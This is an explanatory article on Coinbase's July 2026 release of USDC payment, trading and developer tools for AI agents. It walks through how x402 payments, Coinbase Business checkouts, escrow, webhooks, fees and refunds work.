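# Coinbase's July 2026 USDC payment, trading and developer tools for AI agents

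## What Coinbase announced on July 23, 2026

Coinbase is a US company that runs a cryptocurrency exchange, a marketplace where customers buy, sell and store digital currencies. On July 23, 2026 it released a set of products for AI agents. An AI agent is software driven by an AI model that takes actions, such as buying or trading, on someone's behalf. Stablecoin Insider, in *Coinbase Opens USDC Payments From AI Agents to All Business Customers* (2026), and The Paypers, in *Coinbase enables businesses to accept payments from AI agents*, describe three parts:

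- Companies with a Coinbase Business account, Coinbase's account for firms, can take payments from AI agents in USDC, a digital token meant to stay worth one US dollar. Coinbase said this applied to all of its business customers.
- Coinbase for Agents, which connects a customer's AI agent to that customer's own Coinbase account, gained live market data, including the list of buy and sell orders waiting on the exchange. It also gained conditional trading: the customer states in plain English what should happen if the market does such and such.
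- Programmers got the CDP x402 SDK, a package of ready-made code for adding agent payments to an online service. CDP stands for Coinbase Developer Platform, the part of the company that supplies tools to programmers, and SDK for software development kit.

The merchant payments and the SDK both rely on x402, an open protocol started by Coinbase that puts a payment inside an ordinary web request. For trading, the agent instead sends orders to the customer's exchange account, and no merchant is involved.

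Coinbase Business was a year old in July and still small. Siddharth Coelho-Prabhu, who leads it, told The Block in *Coinbase calls AI payments its 'most high-conviction bet'* (2026) that it had about 5,000 customers, about $1 billion in payments and trading combined, and about 12 employees. Three weeks later, *Coinbase adds AI agent & USDT payments for merchants* (Bacudo, 2026) reported that the unit's payment links, checkouts and invoices had processed more than 100,000 payments. That is roughly twenty per customer, so agent payments opened to a few thousand merchants who, on average, had taken few payments of any kind through these tools.

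### Blockchains, stablecoins and wallets

A blockchain is a public record of transactions that many computers store and check, which makes past entries very hard to alter. Coinbase built the blockchain Base, where most of these payments are recorded. Recording a transaction requires a fee, called gas.

A stablecoin is a blockchain token whose issuer tries to keep its price level with an ordinary currency. Circle issues USDC, a stablecoin that tracks the US dollar. Bacudo notes that crypto traders use it widely to move funds without the price swings of other tokens. Coinbase has a stake in USDC's success. On its payments page, it describes itself as the co-creator and largest distributor of USDC, with nearly $20 billion of it on the platform.

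A wallet is an account on a blockchain, and whoever holds its secret key controls the money in it. The key is a long number, so a program can hold it as easily as a person can. A bank account needs a named owner who can show identification, which an agent doesn't have.

A signature is another number, which the wallet's software computes from the secret key and a message. Anyone can check that the signature fits both the message and the wallet, but only the holder of the key could have produced it. If the message names a sum and a recipient, signing it creates a payment authorization, which permits someone else to move that sum from the signer's wallet to that recipient. Whoever submits the authorization to the blockchain pays the gas. Coinbase's *Accept x402 payments*, a guide for merchants, calls these payments "gasless" because the agent's wallet needs only USDC and no second token to cover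 the fee.

### Why Coinbase built it, and what the traffic figure measures

Coinbase presented the release as a way to fill gaps in what it calls the agentic economy, The Paypers reported. For merchants, the gap is that existing payment systems are designed for a human clicking a button. Card payments also involve credentials, identity checks and the right to dispute a charge. Stablecoin Insider argues that none of this suits software that makes thousands of purchases worth less than a dollar each. Coelho-Prabhu told The Block that his team responded by adding a separate way for agents to pay within a product that already served people. People pay through a form on a web page, while agents send a signed payment to a web address.

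This is a reasonable account of why a merchant would need something new once agents come to buy. But the evidence Coinbase offered that they are coming was about documentation traffic rather than purchases. A Coinbase spokesperson told The Block that, starting in June, around 53% of web traffic to the Base documentation came from agents. According to Stablecoin Insider, June was the first time agents had outnumbered humans there.

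The Base documentation is a manual for programmers. Its *Accepting payments* page consists of commands for creating a payment link and code for running a server that charges for access. An agent that opens such a page is probably helping a programmer write software, and if so, the 53% mostly measures how programmers now work. Some agents may be setting themselves up. When Coinbase for Agents came out, Coinbase gave customers a line to paste into their agent, telling it to fetch the installation instructions from the company's developer site and follow them. That site is separate from the Base documentation, so visits to it are not part of the 53%, but they show how an agent can read a manual without buying anything.

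The figure is also a share of visits, so it would rise if programmers sent agents to read the manual instead of reading it themselves, even if interest in Base didn't grow. Neither outlet gives the number of visits or explains how Coinbase tells an agent's visit from a person's.

In a statement quoted by Stablecoin Insider, Coelho-Prabhu said that agents read Coinbase's developer documentation, create a wallet for themselves "and are ready to shop." Neither Stablecoin Insider nor The Block reports how many of the visiting agents went on to open a wallet and pay for something, which would test his claim. The Block, in the same article as the 53% figure, described the growth in agent payment volumes as "arguably muted." Coelho-Prabhu cited purchases from what he called the digital infrastructure space, which software needs to run. They included credits for OpenRouter (a service that resells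 access to AI models), domain names, and storage from Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses. He expects ordinary shopping to follow very soon, though he has an interest in saying so because he is selling the product.

*Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (Roberts, 2026) gives a different reason to expect growth: Stripe, Visa and Google are also major players in the field, and large companies are investing heavily. This is better evidence of what the payments industry believes than the documentation traffic is, but it shows investment in building payment systems, not spending by agents.

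### From AgentKit to the August update

Coinbase had been releasing pieces of this system since 2024, often under similar names.

- 2024: Coinbase released AgentKit, with which programmers could give an agent a wallet.
- May 2025: Coinbase launched x402.
- June 2025: Coinbase Business began. The Block treats this as its official launch, while PYMNTS's *Coinbase Enables Businesses to Get Paid by AI Agents* (2026) describes a waitlist for early access to a test version.
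- October 2025: Coinbase released Payments MCP, which gave AI models such as Claude and Gemini a wallet and a directory of services that they could pay for through x402, as reported in PYMNTS's *Coinbase Enables AI Agents to Access On-Chain Financial Tools*. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to give an AI model access to outside tools.
- February 2026: Coinbase released Agentic Wallets, which extended AgentKit with ready-made wallets for agents and preset security limits, according to Lourdesamy (2026), in *Coinbase Launches ‘Agentic Wallets’ to Power Autonomous AI Payments*.
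- June 11, 2026: Coinbase launched Coinbase for Agents.
- July 23, 2026: Coinbase released the merchant payments, the additions to Coinbase for Agents and the SDK.
- August 11, 2026: Coinbase updated Coinbase Business again, adding among other things payments in USDT, a rival dollar stablecoin from the company Tether.

Coinbase for Agents was already six weeks old on July 23, although The Block wrote that day that Coinbase was shipping it. SiliconANGLE (2026) covered its launch on June 11, and Coinbase's own post from that time describes it as available immediately. In June, customers could already have an agent trade cryptocurrencies and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) from either their main account or an isolated portfolio. They could also choose how much to delegate. SiliconANGLE's examples include a single recommendation, one trade a day for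 a week, and a strategy that the agent runs on its own.

The June version of Coinbase for Agents did not support payment through x402, although Coinbase had promised in a headline that an agent could "trade and pay". In its post, Coinbase said only that x402 payment would come soon. The Coinbase documentation index now lists paying for premium data via x402 and trading US shares among the product's functions. It lists Agentic Wallet as a separate product. Agentic Wallet gives an agent its own wallet on a blockchain, whereas Coinbase for Agents gives an agent access to the customer's existing account.

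The other date that causes confusion is August 11. PYMNTS reported that day that Coinbase Business now let companies get paid by AI agents, following a Coinbase blog post that listed this among several upgrades. Coinbase had already announced that feature on July 23. The August additions were USDT, reusable payment links, prices that the buyer can choose within limits, a product catalogue, and a form that collects the buyer's name and address with the payment. According to *Accept x402 payments*, people paying on a checkout's web page can use either USDC or USDT, but an agent must pay in USDC on Base, and the merchant receives USDC in every case.

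### One purchase from start to finish

To see which product does what, suppose a small company sells historical weather records at 50 cents a file, and an insurance analyst's agent needs the rainfall for one county. Coinbase's *x402 API integration*, a guide for companies that charge for data or software this way, gives the order of events.

The agent first needs money, so the analyst sets up a wallet for it and sends in, say, $20 of USDC on Base. The wallet can come from the Coinbase Developer Platform, whose new SDK includes managed wallets and spending controls, or from another supplier whose software can handle the kind of x402 payment that Coinbase's checkouts use.

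The agent then requests the file from the weather company's server. The server has no record of a payment, so it sends a request to Coinbase Business to create a 50-cent checkout, which is a single payment request. Coinbase returns a web address for the checkout, and the server passes it to the agent with the standard web code 402, "Payment Required". The protocol is named after this code.

Next, the agent's wallet software signs an authorization for 50 cents and sends it to the address, which Coinbase hosts. Coinbase checks the signature, the amount and the wallet's balance. If all three pass, the 50 cents go into escrow, meaning they have left the analyst's control but have not yet reached the seller. Coinbase then collects the money, the payment settles on Base, and Coinbase notifies the weather company's server. The server releases the file only after it receives this notice. The 50 cents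 arrive as USDC in the company's Coinbase Business account.

Coinbase checked the signature on the agent's payment, so the weather company did not have to. This lends some support to Coelho-Prabhu's claim that selling to agents is no extra work for a business. The claim fits best where a merchant already creates checkouts through Coinbase's programming interface, because that merchant gets the agent's address along with the usual web page and only has to pass it on. The weather company had more to do. It needed code that creates a checkout for each request, waits for Coinbase's notice and then hands over the file. That code also has to check Coinbase's signature on the notice, since a forged notice could otherwise release the file without payment.

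Two other parts of the announcement look narrower in the documentation. Coelho-Prabhu told The Block that payments settle on Base or other chains, but an agent paying a Coinbase Business checkout can use only Base. Coinbase opened the feature to all business customers on July 23, but according to the integration guide as of August, a new checkout might still have no agent address, which means Coinbase has not yet switched that account over to agent payments.

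This purchase did not involve Coinbase for Agents. The analyst would use it to have the agent act on the rainfall data, for instance by trading a futures contract. The agent would then send its order to the analyst's own Coinbase account.

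## How an x402 payment works

In the weather example, the analyst's 50 cents went into escrow because Coinbase Business uses auth-capture, an x402 payment scheme covered in the next section. The default scheme, exact, sends a fixed sum straight from the buyer's wallet to the seller's, without escrow. An x402 payment involves three programs, which are the buyer's client, the seller's server, and a facilitator that checks the payment for the seller and submits it to the blockchain. Under the x402 specification, a seller can run its own facilitator or use someone else's, such as Coinbase's.

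Suppose an agent has 1 USDC in its wallet and wants a market report that costs 0.01 USDC, or one cent.

### From the request to the report

x402 normally travels over HTTP, the rules by which browsers and other programs request pages and files from web servers. An HTTP message can include headers, which are labelled lines of text separate from the page or file itself, and x402 puts its payment data there. Coinbase divides the exchange into nine steps:

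1. The agent's software requests the report.
2. The server replies with the code 402 and a PAYMENT-REQUIRED header, which contains the terms of payment.
3. The agent's software signs an authorization for one cent and repeats the request, this time with the authorization in a PAYMENT-SIGNATURE header.
4. The server sends the authorization and its own copy of the terms to the facilitator for verification.
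5. The facilitator replies that the payment is valid, or gives a reason why it isn't, such as insufficient funds.
6. The server prepares the report.
7. The server asks the facilitator to settle the payment.
8. The facilitator submits the authorization to the blockchain and sends the server the result, including an identifier for the transaction.
9. The server delivers the report, with the transaction identifier in a PAYMENT-RESPONSE header.

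The terms in step 2 list the payment scheme, the blockchain, the token, the seller's wallet, the price and the longest time the payment may take. Token programs count in whole numbers, so the price is given in atomic units, the smallest amounts the token allows. According to Circle, USDC has six decimal places, so one cent is 10,000 units. A seller can also offer a choice of terms. In an example from x402's *Payment Schemes*, a weather service accepts payment on test versions of two blockchains, Base and Solana, and the buyer's software picks an option it supports.

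Version 2 of the protocol changed the header names in December 2025. Version 1 used X-PAYMENT for the signed payment and X-PAYMENT-RESPONSE for the receipt, and it put the terms in the body of the server's reply. Some recent work still uses the old names, including *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, a July 2026 security study by Wang, Yang and colleagues. According to API Evangelist, the project maintains both versions, and every message contains a version number.

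### What the agent signs

On Base, USDC is a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that records how much USDC each wallet owns. To pay someone, an owner ordinarily submits a transaction to the contract and pays the gas. USDC also supports an alternative proposed in *ERC-3009* (Kim, Britz and Knott, 2020), in which the owner signs a message with six fields and someone else submits it. x402's documents call this standard EIP-3009.

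| Field | Meaning | Value for the report |
|---|---|---|
| from | The wallet that pays | The agent's wallet address |
| to | The wallet that receives the money | The seller's wallet address |
| value | The sum in atomic units | 10000 |
| validAfter | The time after which the authorization works | 1768841386 (16:49:46 UTC on January 19, 2026) |
| validBefore | The time at which it expires | 1768841492 (16:51:32 UTC the same day) |
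| nonce | A random 32-byte number that makes the authorization usable only once | 0x33b4…d9e4 |

The two times count seconds from the start of 1970. They come from an example by Wang and colleagues and are 106 seconds apart.

When the facilitator submits the message, the USDC contract checks that the current time falls within the window, that this wallet has not used the nonce before, and that the signature matches both the message and the paying wallet. It then marks the nonce as used and moves the money out of the wallet named in the message. Anyone can submit the message, so the agent needs no gas. If the facilitator changed 10,000 to 20,000, or replaced the seller's address with its own, the signature would no longer match and the contract would reject the payment. The signature also covers the token contract's address and the blockchain's ID number, so nobody can reuse it for another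 token or on another chain.

The nonce is random, whereas ordinary transactions on Ethereum (the blockchain whose rules Base follows) are numbered consecutively. Kim and colleagues point out that if signed authorizations were also numbered consecutively, one that arrived out of turn would fail, and two applications using the same wallet could accidentally pick the same number. With random nonces, an agent can sign twenty purchases at once and they can settle in any order.

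The signature doesn't identify the product, because the report's web address is sent alongside the signed message rather than inside it. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the signature therefore ties the payment to a seller and a sum but not to a particular purchase. If the seller has two reports at one cent each, only the seller's software can ensure that the payment for one doesn't unlock the other.

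The six fields also don't make the payment conditional on the report being delivered. Anyone who obtains the authorization, including the seller, can submit it before it expires. The standard has an optional function for cancelling an authorization, but the cancellation is itself a blockchain transaction and must be processed before the payment. In practice, the agent's decision to pay is final once its software has sent the signature.

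Kim and colleagues also defined a stricter version of the transfer, which only the recipient can submit. x402's "exact" scheme uses the open version, so a facilitator can submit payments on a seller's behalf. Under the stricter version, the seller would have to submit them and deal with the blockchain and its gas directly.

### Between verification and settlement

Verification happens off the blockchain and costs no gas. The x402 specification requires six checks: the signature is genuine, the wallet has enough money, the authorized amount covers the price, the authorization is within its time window, its details match the seller's terms, and a simulated transfer succeeds. The facilitator needs the seller's own copy of the terms because the buyer's software could have altered the price in the copy it sent back.

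After the facilitator approves the payment, the money is still in the agent's wallet. The table shows the one-cent purchase before and after that approval.

| Moment | Agent | Seller | Facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | 1.00 USDC | No payment | Funds for gas |
| After the 402 reply | 1.00 USDC and the terms | No payment | Funds for gas |
| After the signed request | 1.00 USDC | An authorization for 0.01 USDC | Funds for gas |
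| After verification | 1.00 USDC, still free to spend | The authorization and the facilitator's approval | A copy of the authorization |
| After the work | 1.00 USDC, still free to spend | The authorization and the finished report | A copy of the authorization |
| After settlement | 0.99 USDC | 0.01 USDC and the finished report | Funds for gas, less the fee for this transaction |
| After the response | 0.99 USDC, the report and the transaction identifier | 0.01 USDC | No further role |

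The seller faces the most risk between producing the report and settling the payment. If the agent spends its whole dollar elsewhere in that time, the transfer fails. The seller can still withhold the report, so it loses only the production cost. That cost is almost nothing for a stored file, but it can exceed the sale price if the server ran a large AI model to write the report.

A payment can also fail because the work is slow. If the report takes three minutes to produce, the 106-second authorization expires before the seller asks for settlement, even if the agent still has the money. The seller can prevent this by setting a longer time limit in its terms, but this lengthens the period in which the agent's balance might change.

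Wang and colleagues note that real servers may release the product right after verification, without waiting for settlement. The buyer gets a faster reply, but the seller can no longer withhold the product if the payment fails. Their study and one by Ling and colleagues found ways to exploit this gap, which the section on security flaws covers.

Verifying a payment before submitting it to the blockchain lets the facilitator reject bad payments for free. Submitting every payment immediately would be simpler, but failed transactions still cost gas, which matters on a one-cent sale. Verifying first also lets the seller start work without waiting for the blockchain. Ling and colleagues describe separating verification from settlement as a deliberate choice that underlies the protocol's claim to handle many payments quickly.

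### What the facilitator can and cannot do

A facilitator never holds the money in an exact payment. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that supports x402, describes the facilitator's job as verifying and broadcasting a payment that the client has already signed. According to x402's *Scheme*, the specification for exact payments on Base and similar blockchains, the facilitator cannot change the amount or the destination. It also cannot move money without the payer's signature.

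The seller still relies on the facilitator to report correctly. If the facilitator wrongly reported the payment as valid in step 5, the seller would work for nothing. If it wrongly reported success in step 8, the seller would hand over the product without being paid. The seller could detect a false report of success by looking up the transaction identifier on the public blockchain, but it would then be doing some of the work it hired the facilitator to do.

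A facilitator can also refuse or delay a payment. Coinbase screens payments against the sanctions lists of the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control and declines those that involve sanctioned or high-risk addresses. The money stays in the buyer's wallet if the facilitator refuses the payment or delays it until the authorization expires. Because an exact authorization is not tied to a particular facilitator, the seller can submit it to another one while it is still valid.

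The seller is responsible for preventing duplicate deliveries. Ling and colleagues assume only that a facilitator checks a signature and a balance at one moment, without remembering earlier requests. If the agent's software loses its connection and sends the same paid request twice, the blockchain will accept the payment only once, but the server might deliver twice. In its seller guide, *Charge for an API*, Base tells sellers to keep their own record of what they have delivered, separate from the facilitator's reply, so that they don't deliver a one-time product again when a request is repeated.

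### Exact, upto and batch-settlement

The exact scheme suits anything whose price the seller knows in advance. x402's *Exact* lists file downloads, paywalled pages and fixed-price data requests as examples, and the one-cent report is another.

A fixed price fits poorly when the cost depends on the work. A company that charges for answers from an AI model may not know how long an answer will be until the model has written it. x402's upto scheme lets the buyer sign for a maximum amount and the seller charge for actual use. In an example from Base, the buyer authorizes up to $0.10, the answer uses $0.04 worth of computing, and the seller collects $0.04.

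An EIP-3009 authorization can't do this because the signed message includes the sum. Upto instead uses Permit2, a contract from the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap that can move tokens on an owner's behalf. The buyer must first approve Permit2's access, once for each token. This approval is a blockchain transaction, so it requires gas. Coinbase pays that gas if the token supports the EIP-2612 standard. For other tokens, the buyer submits the approval and pays the gas, and every later payment is free of gas.

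With upto, the buyer's signature also protects less. The security firm Cantina reviewed Coinbase's contracts for the scheme, and its report, *Coinbase x402*, describes a flaw in an early version. The signature fixed the maximum and the recipient, but not the final sum or who could submit the payment. An outsider who saw a pending payment could have submitted it first, for almost nothing or for the full maximum. The money would still have reached the right seller, and Cantina rated the flaw low risk.

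Coinbase fixed it by adding the facilitator's address to what the buyer signs, so only that facilitator can settle the payment. Cantina confirmed the fix but noted that it concentrated power in the facilitator. In the $0.10 example, the contract prevents the charge from exceeding ten cents. Within that limit, the accuracy of the charge depends on the seller's measurement and on the facilitator submitting the figure faithfully.

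Exact and upto both need one blockchain transaction per sale. An agent that buys a thousand price quotes at a tenth of a cent each therefore needs a thousand transactions to move one dollar. To address this, engineers from Cloudflare and Coinbase presented a scheme on May 11, 2026 in which the buyer pays with a running series of signed IOUs (Whiteside, Roscoe and colleagues, *Introducing x402 Batch Settlement*).

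The agent first deposits money, say $1, in an escrow contract on the blockchain. With each request, it sends a voucher, which is a signed message giving the total the seller may collect so far. The first voucher is for $0.001, the second for $0.002 and the thousandth for $1.00. Each total covers all earlier requests, so the seller needs to keep only the latest voucher. The server checks the voucher's signature and replies at once, and the seller collects the money on the blockchain later.

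To collect, the seller submits the latest voucher in a claim transaction, which can include vouchers from many buyers. A second transaction sends the claimed money to the seller's wallet. Including the deposit, paying for the thousand quotes takes about three transactions. The seller can also charge less than the maximum for any single request, as with upto.

The savings depend on the size of the deposit. According to x402's *Batch Settlement*, the buyer's software by default deposits five times the maximum price of one request. If quotes cost a tenth of a cent each, the deposit is half a cent, which covers five quotes. At this setting, an agent would need about 200 deposits for its thousand quotes, and each deposit is a blockchain transaction. Someone who expects heavy use therefore has to raise the multiple, but a larger deposit ties up more money with one seller.

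The buyer can recover what it doesn't spend. The seller's software can refund an idle deposit, or the buyer can start a withdrawal, which takes effect after a delay that gives the seller time to collect what it is owed. In x402's sample code, the delay is one day and the seller claims vouchers every minute. A seller that loses its latest voucher, for instance because a server restarts before saving it, loses its proof of what the buyer owes, so the documentation recommends permanent storage.

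### Payments on Solana

As of November 2026, Coinbase's facilitator supports all three schemes on Base but only exact on Solana. On Solana, the agent's software writes a complete transaction and signs its own part, instead of signing a separate authorization for the facilitator to submit to a token contract. The transaction names the facilitator as the party that pays the fee. Under x402's *Exact Scheme*, the specification for Solana, the facilitator inspects the transaction, adds the missing signature and submits it.

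The buyer still needs no second token for fees, but the facilitator now signs a transaction that a stranger wrote. A careless facilitator could approve a transfer out of its own wallet. To prevent this, the specification allows only three instructions, in a fixed order: two that set limits on computing and its price, and one that transfers the token. The facilitator's address must not appear in any of them, and the transfer must match the seller's price exactly. The x402 rules also require a cap on the computing price, because a buyer could otherwise make the facilitator pay needlessly high fees.

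### How this differs from a card payment

Wang and colleagues compare x402's verification with authorization and its settlement with capture, the two stages of a card payment. To authorize a payment, the bank that issued the card checks that the card is valid, that enough credit is available and that nothing suggests fraud, then places a hold on the money. The merchant captures the payment later by collecting the final amount. Hotels and petrol stations use the time between the two stages to work out the bill.

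The resemblance is mostly in the order of the steps. A card hold sets money aside for the merchant, whereas verifying an exact payment in x402 shows only that the wallet had enough at that moment. A card issuer can also lend the customer the money, but no bank backs the buyer in x402, so the wallet must contain the full sum when the payment settles. Batch-settlement and auth-capture are closer to a hold because the buyer's money is already in escrow when the seller starts work.

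The largest difference from a card payment is that neither the buyer nor the facilitator can reverse an exact or upto payment once it has settled. A cardholder who receives nothing can dispute the charge, and the bank may reverse it (a chargeback). An x402 buyer who wants the money back must ask the seller to return it in a new payment. Coinbase tells sellers that this protects them from fraudulent reversals and leaves buyers responsible for choosing whom to pay.

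This tradeoff is reasonable for a one-cent report, because a dispute would cost everyone involved more than a cent and a cheated agent can stop buying from that seller. It is less reasonable at higher prices, or when an agent makes thousands of small purchases and no one checks what arrived.

Cloudflare saw an early need for something closer to card billing. In *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*, Allen, Whiteside and colleagues proposed a "deferred" scheme for programs that collect web pages in bulk. The program would sign a commitment for each page, and the website's operator could charge the total later, to a card or bank account if both sides preferred. The delay was partly to leave time for disputes. The batch-settlement scheme that Cloudflare and Coinbase introduced in 2026 also postpones the transfer, but it can refund only money the seller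 has not yet claimed.

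## How a business is paid by an agent

Coinbase Business merchants take agent payments through checkouts, which use the auth-capture scheme. The merchant never handles the agent's signed payment, and Coinbase tells the merchant whether it went through.

### Creating a checkout

The merchant's software starts by sending Coinbase a price and a currency. According to Coinbase's *Create Checkout*, the price can range from $0.01 to $100 million, in whole cents. The merchant can set it in USDC or in an ordinary currency such as Singapore dollars, which Coinbase converts into USDC at the exchange rate when the merchant creates the checkout. The merchant can also attach an order number and choose when the checkout expires.

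Coinbase replies with an ID for the checkout and two web addresses:

- `url` opens a payment page for people.
- `x402_url` is for agents, whose software sends it a signed payment without opening a page.

The merchant gives the `x402_url` to the agent, waits until the checkout's status is COMPLETED, and then delivers. Each checkout accepts only one payment, so the merchant needs a new one for every sale. Coinbase advises merchants to save the `x402_url` because the list of a merchant's checkouts doesn't include it, though they can still retrieve it by looking up the checkout by its ID.

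A shop that ships goods should get the delivery address before it creates a checkout for an agent. The form Coinbase added in August to collect a buyer's name and address is part of the payment page, which an agent doesn't open when it pays.

### What the escrow does

Auth-capture splits a payment into two transfers. The first moves the buyer's money into escrow, and Coinbase then calls the payment "authorized". The second, called the capture, moves the money from escrow to the merchant. As in an exact payment, the agent's software signs an EIP-3009 message and needs no gas.

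Coinbase's checkout guides do not identify the escrow contract, but Coinbase and Shopify, which runs software for online shops, have published a design for this kind of payment, the Commerce Payments Protocol. As Base describes it, a smart contract holds the money, and a service called an operator submits the transactions. The buyer's signature covers the recipient, the token, the maximum sum, the deadlines and the operator's address, so the operator cannot send the money to someone else. It can only capture the money for the merchant or void the payment, which returns the money to the buyer. If it does neither before the deadline, the buyer can reclaim the money directly from the contract.

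Capturing and voiding are most useful when an order changes after the buyer pays. Coinbase's *Payment Sessions* gives an example in which a merchant authorizes $100, captures $60 and then $30, voids the last $10, and later refunds $20. A shop might do this if it sent an order in two parcels, found one item out of stock and accepted a return of another. It would keep $70 before fees.

That example comes from Payment Acceptance, a separate Coinbase product for payment companies, marketplaces and large businesses. Merchants on Coinbase Business have less control. They can create, find, deactivate and refund checkouts through the API, but they can't use it to capture or void a payment. Coinbase starts the capture as soon as the authorization succeeds.

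For a Coinbase Business merchant, the escrow mainly prevents the agent from spending the same money elsewhere before the payment settles. It does little for the buyer, because the capture doesn't depend on delivery and Coinbase tells merchants to deliver only after the capture has settled. As with an exact payment, a buyer whose file never arrives has already paid for it.

### Checkout states and safe retries

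The merchant tracks a payment by the checkout's status. The table combines Coinbase's definitions from late November 2026 with its advice to merchants.

| Status | Meaning | What the merchant should do |
|---|---|---|
| ACTIVE | The checkout can accept a payment, or Coinbase has not yet detected one | Wait |
| PROCESSING | Coinbase has begun capturing the money | Wait |
| COMPLETED | The capture has settled | Deliver |
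| FAILED | A payment error has ended the checkout | Create a new checkout |
| EXPIRED | The deadline has passed | Create a new checkout if the buyer still wants to pay |
| DEACTIVATED | The merchant has cancelled the checkout | Create a new checkout if the sale is back on |
| PARTIALLY_REFUNDED or REFUNDED | The merchant has returned some or all of the money | Update its own records |

A merchant that checks the status once a minute may see it change directly from ACTIVE to COMPLETED, so Coinbase tells programmers not to write software that waits for PROCESSING.

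A checkout remains usable after many types of failed payment. Suppose an agent has 30 cents and tries to buy the 50-cent weather file from the first section. Coinbase replies with another 402 that lists insufficient balance as the reason, and the checkout stays ACTIVE. The agent's owner can then add money, and the agent can pay at the same address. The agent can also retry safely after a bad signature, a wrong amount or an authorization outside its time window.

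A FAILED checkout is final. The `x402_url` leads to a payment session, which is Coinbase's record of the payment. Coinbase's *Authorization* explains that a session allows one authorization and can't be reused if that authorization fails. An authorization could fail if the wallet had enough money when Coinbase first checked it but was empty by the time of the transfer into escrow.

A lost connection is harder to handle, because the agent may not know whether its payment arrived. Retrying the same checkout cannot buy the file twice, since the checkout accepts only one payment. But if the agent asks the merchant for a new checkout and pays that too, it could buy the same file twice. Before asking for a new checkout, the agent should use the old one's ID to check whether the payment arrived.

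Checkouts expire after 24 hours unless the merchant chooses another time. As of August, the `x402_url` stopped accepting payments after 24 hours even if the merchant had set a later deadline. If an agent returned on the third day of a week-long checkout, the merchant would have needed to create a new one.

### A paid data service, request by request

A company can use checkouts to charge for an API, a web address at which software requests data or other services. Coinbase's *Build an x402-Paid API with Checkouts*, published in its August version with complete sample code, shows how the merchant's server and the agent's software coordinate. For the weather file, the exchange would go as follows:

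1. The agent's software requests the file and includes a random ID for this purchase.
2. The weather company's server sends that ID to Coinbase with its request for a 50-cent checkout. If the agent repeats its request, Coinbase returns the same checkout instead of creating another.
3. The server replies to the agent with the code 402, the `x402_url`, the checkout's ID and the price.
4. The agent's software contacts the `x402_url`. Coinbase replies with its own 402 and the payment terms, and the software sends back a signed payment.
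5. Coinbase replies with 200, the web's standard code for a successful request.
6. The agent's software asks the weather company for the file again, this time giving the checkout's ID. The server has no confirmation of payment yet, so it replies with 202, which means that it has accepted the request but not finished it.
7. Coinbase captures the money and sends the server a webhook, an automatic notice that the checkout is COMPLETED. The server checks the notice's signature and records the checkout as paid.
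8. The agent's software asks once more and receives the file.

The exchange contains two 402 replies, and only Coinbase's follows the x402 format. In the sample code, the weather company's reply puts the `x402_url` in the body and has no PAYMENT-REQUIRED header. Ordinary x402 software reads the payment terms from that header, so it can't pay from this reply alone. For this step, the agent needs either a few lines of code or an AI model that can work out what to do from the reply.

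Coinbase says it takes a few seconds to capture the payment and deliver the notice. The sample agent requests the file every two seconds and gives up after 30 attempts, or about a minute. If the notice arrives later than that, the agent has paid but has no file. It can still collect the file later if it has kept the checkout's ID.

The sample server also needs changes before a business relies on it. It keeps its list of paid checkouts in memory and would lose the list in a restart, so Coinbase tells merchants to use permanent storage. It also never marks a checkout's ID as used, so anyone who has the ID of a paid checkout can download the file repeatedly. That may be acceptable for a rainfall table, but a company that charges for each download must record each delivery. If it sells several files, it must also record which file each checkout was for.

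Merchants verify webhooks with a secret that Coinbase provides when they sign up for them. The August sample code reads the signature from the X-Hook0-Signature header. By late November, Coinbase had deprecated that name in favour of X-Webhook-Signature, but was still sending both headers with identical values. The August code therefore still worked in November, but will stop working when Coinbase removes the old header. A merchant whose server can't receive webhooks can poll the checkout's status instead.

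### Why a 200 reply does not mean the merchant has been paid

In step 5, Coinbase sends the 200 response to the agent without involving the merchant. Coinbase says in its November guide that this response means the payment is authorized and the money is in escrow. The payment has not yet been captured at this point.

In Coinbase's *Authorize a payment session with x402*, the technical reference as of early December, an authorization that returns a 200 can be "pending", "succeeded" or "failed". Coinbase's example shows "pending" beside a message that the payment "was successfully submitted". On this description, software can receive a 200 while the transfer into escrow is still under way. The two pages differ on how far the payment has got, but in both the merchant has not yet received the money.

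A programmer who has worked with exact payments could easily make this mistake. In an exact payment, the seller's server usually settles the payment before it sends its 200 reply, so the reply comes with the product and a receipt. With a checkout, an agent could show the merchant a genuine 200 from Coinbase, and the merchant might still never be paid. A similar mistake is possible with human customers, because Coinbase can send them back to the merchant's "payment successful" page while the checkout is still ACTIVE.

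Waiting a few seconds does the merchant little harm, and makes no difference to a shop that ships a parcel the next day. A data company that wants to answer faster could deliver before the status is COMPLETED, but it would risk not being paid, as does a seller that delivers before an exact payment settles.

### Fees and what the merchant receives

After the capture, Coinbase credits the merchant's Coinbase Business account with USDC. Coinbase holds that balance for the merchant, whereas an exact payment goes directly to a wallet that the seller chooses. The merchant gives up that control in exchange for an account that lets it withdraw money to a bank.

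Coinbase charges a fee on every payment made through its checkouts, payment links and invoices. It does not publish the general rate. Coinbase tells merchants to find the rate for their account by starting to create a payment link. Every checkout also lists the total, the fee and the net amount.

A sample reply in Coinbase's refund documentation deducts a $1.25 fee from a $100.00 total, although sample figures may not match any real rate. FinCobra's *Coinbase Commerce Alternative 2026* (2026) reports a 1% fee for merchants who moved from Coinbase Commerce, an older payment service that closed on March 31, 2026. FinCobra sells a competing checkout, but it attributes the 1% to Coinbase's own pages and gives no figure for other merchants. At 1%, the weather company would keep 49.5 cents of each 50-cent sale.

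Coinbase promoted the service as cheaper than credit cards. Bacudo noted that the August announcement disclosed no specific fees, so a merchant can't check that claim until it has an account and sees its rate.

The minimum price also prevents a merchant from using a checkout to sell single stock quotes for a tenth of a cent each. The merchant would have to sell them in bundles of ten or more, or take x402 payments through its own server, which the next section covers. A checkout can't charge 1.5 cents either.

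### Refunds

Only the merchant can start a refund. It can return all or part of a completed checkout's payment, in one or more refunds of at least one cent each. If it refunds $15 of a $40 purchase, the checkout becomes PARTIALLY_REFUNDED and the merchant can still return the remaining $25.

Refunds come from the merchant's own USDC balance at Coinbase rather than from the buyer's original payment. A merchant that moves its takings to a bank every evening may therefore need to add USDC to the account before it can issue refunds. Refunds take time to process and can fail, so Coinbase advises merchants to check the status of the refund itself.

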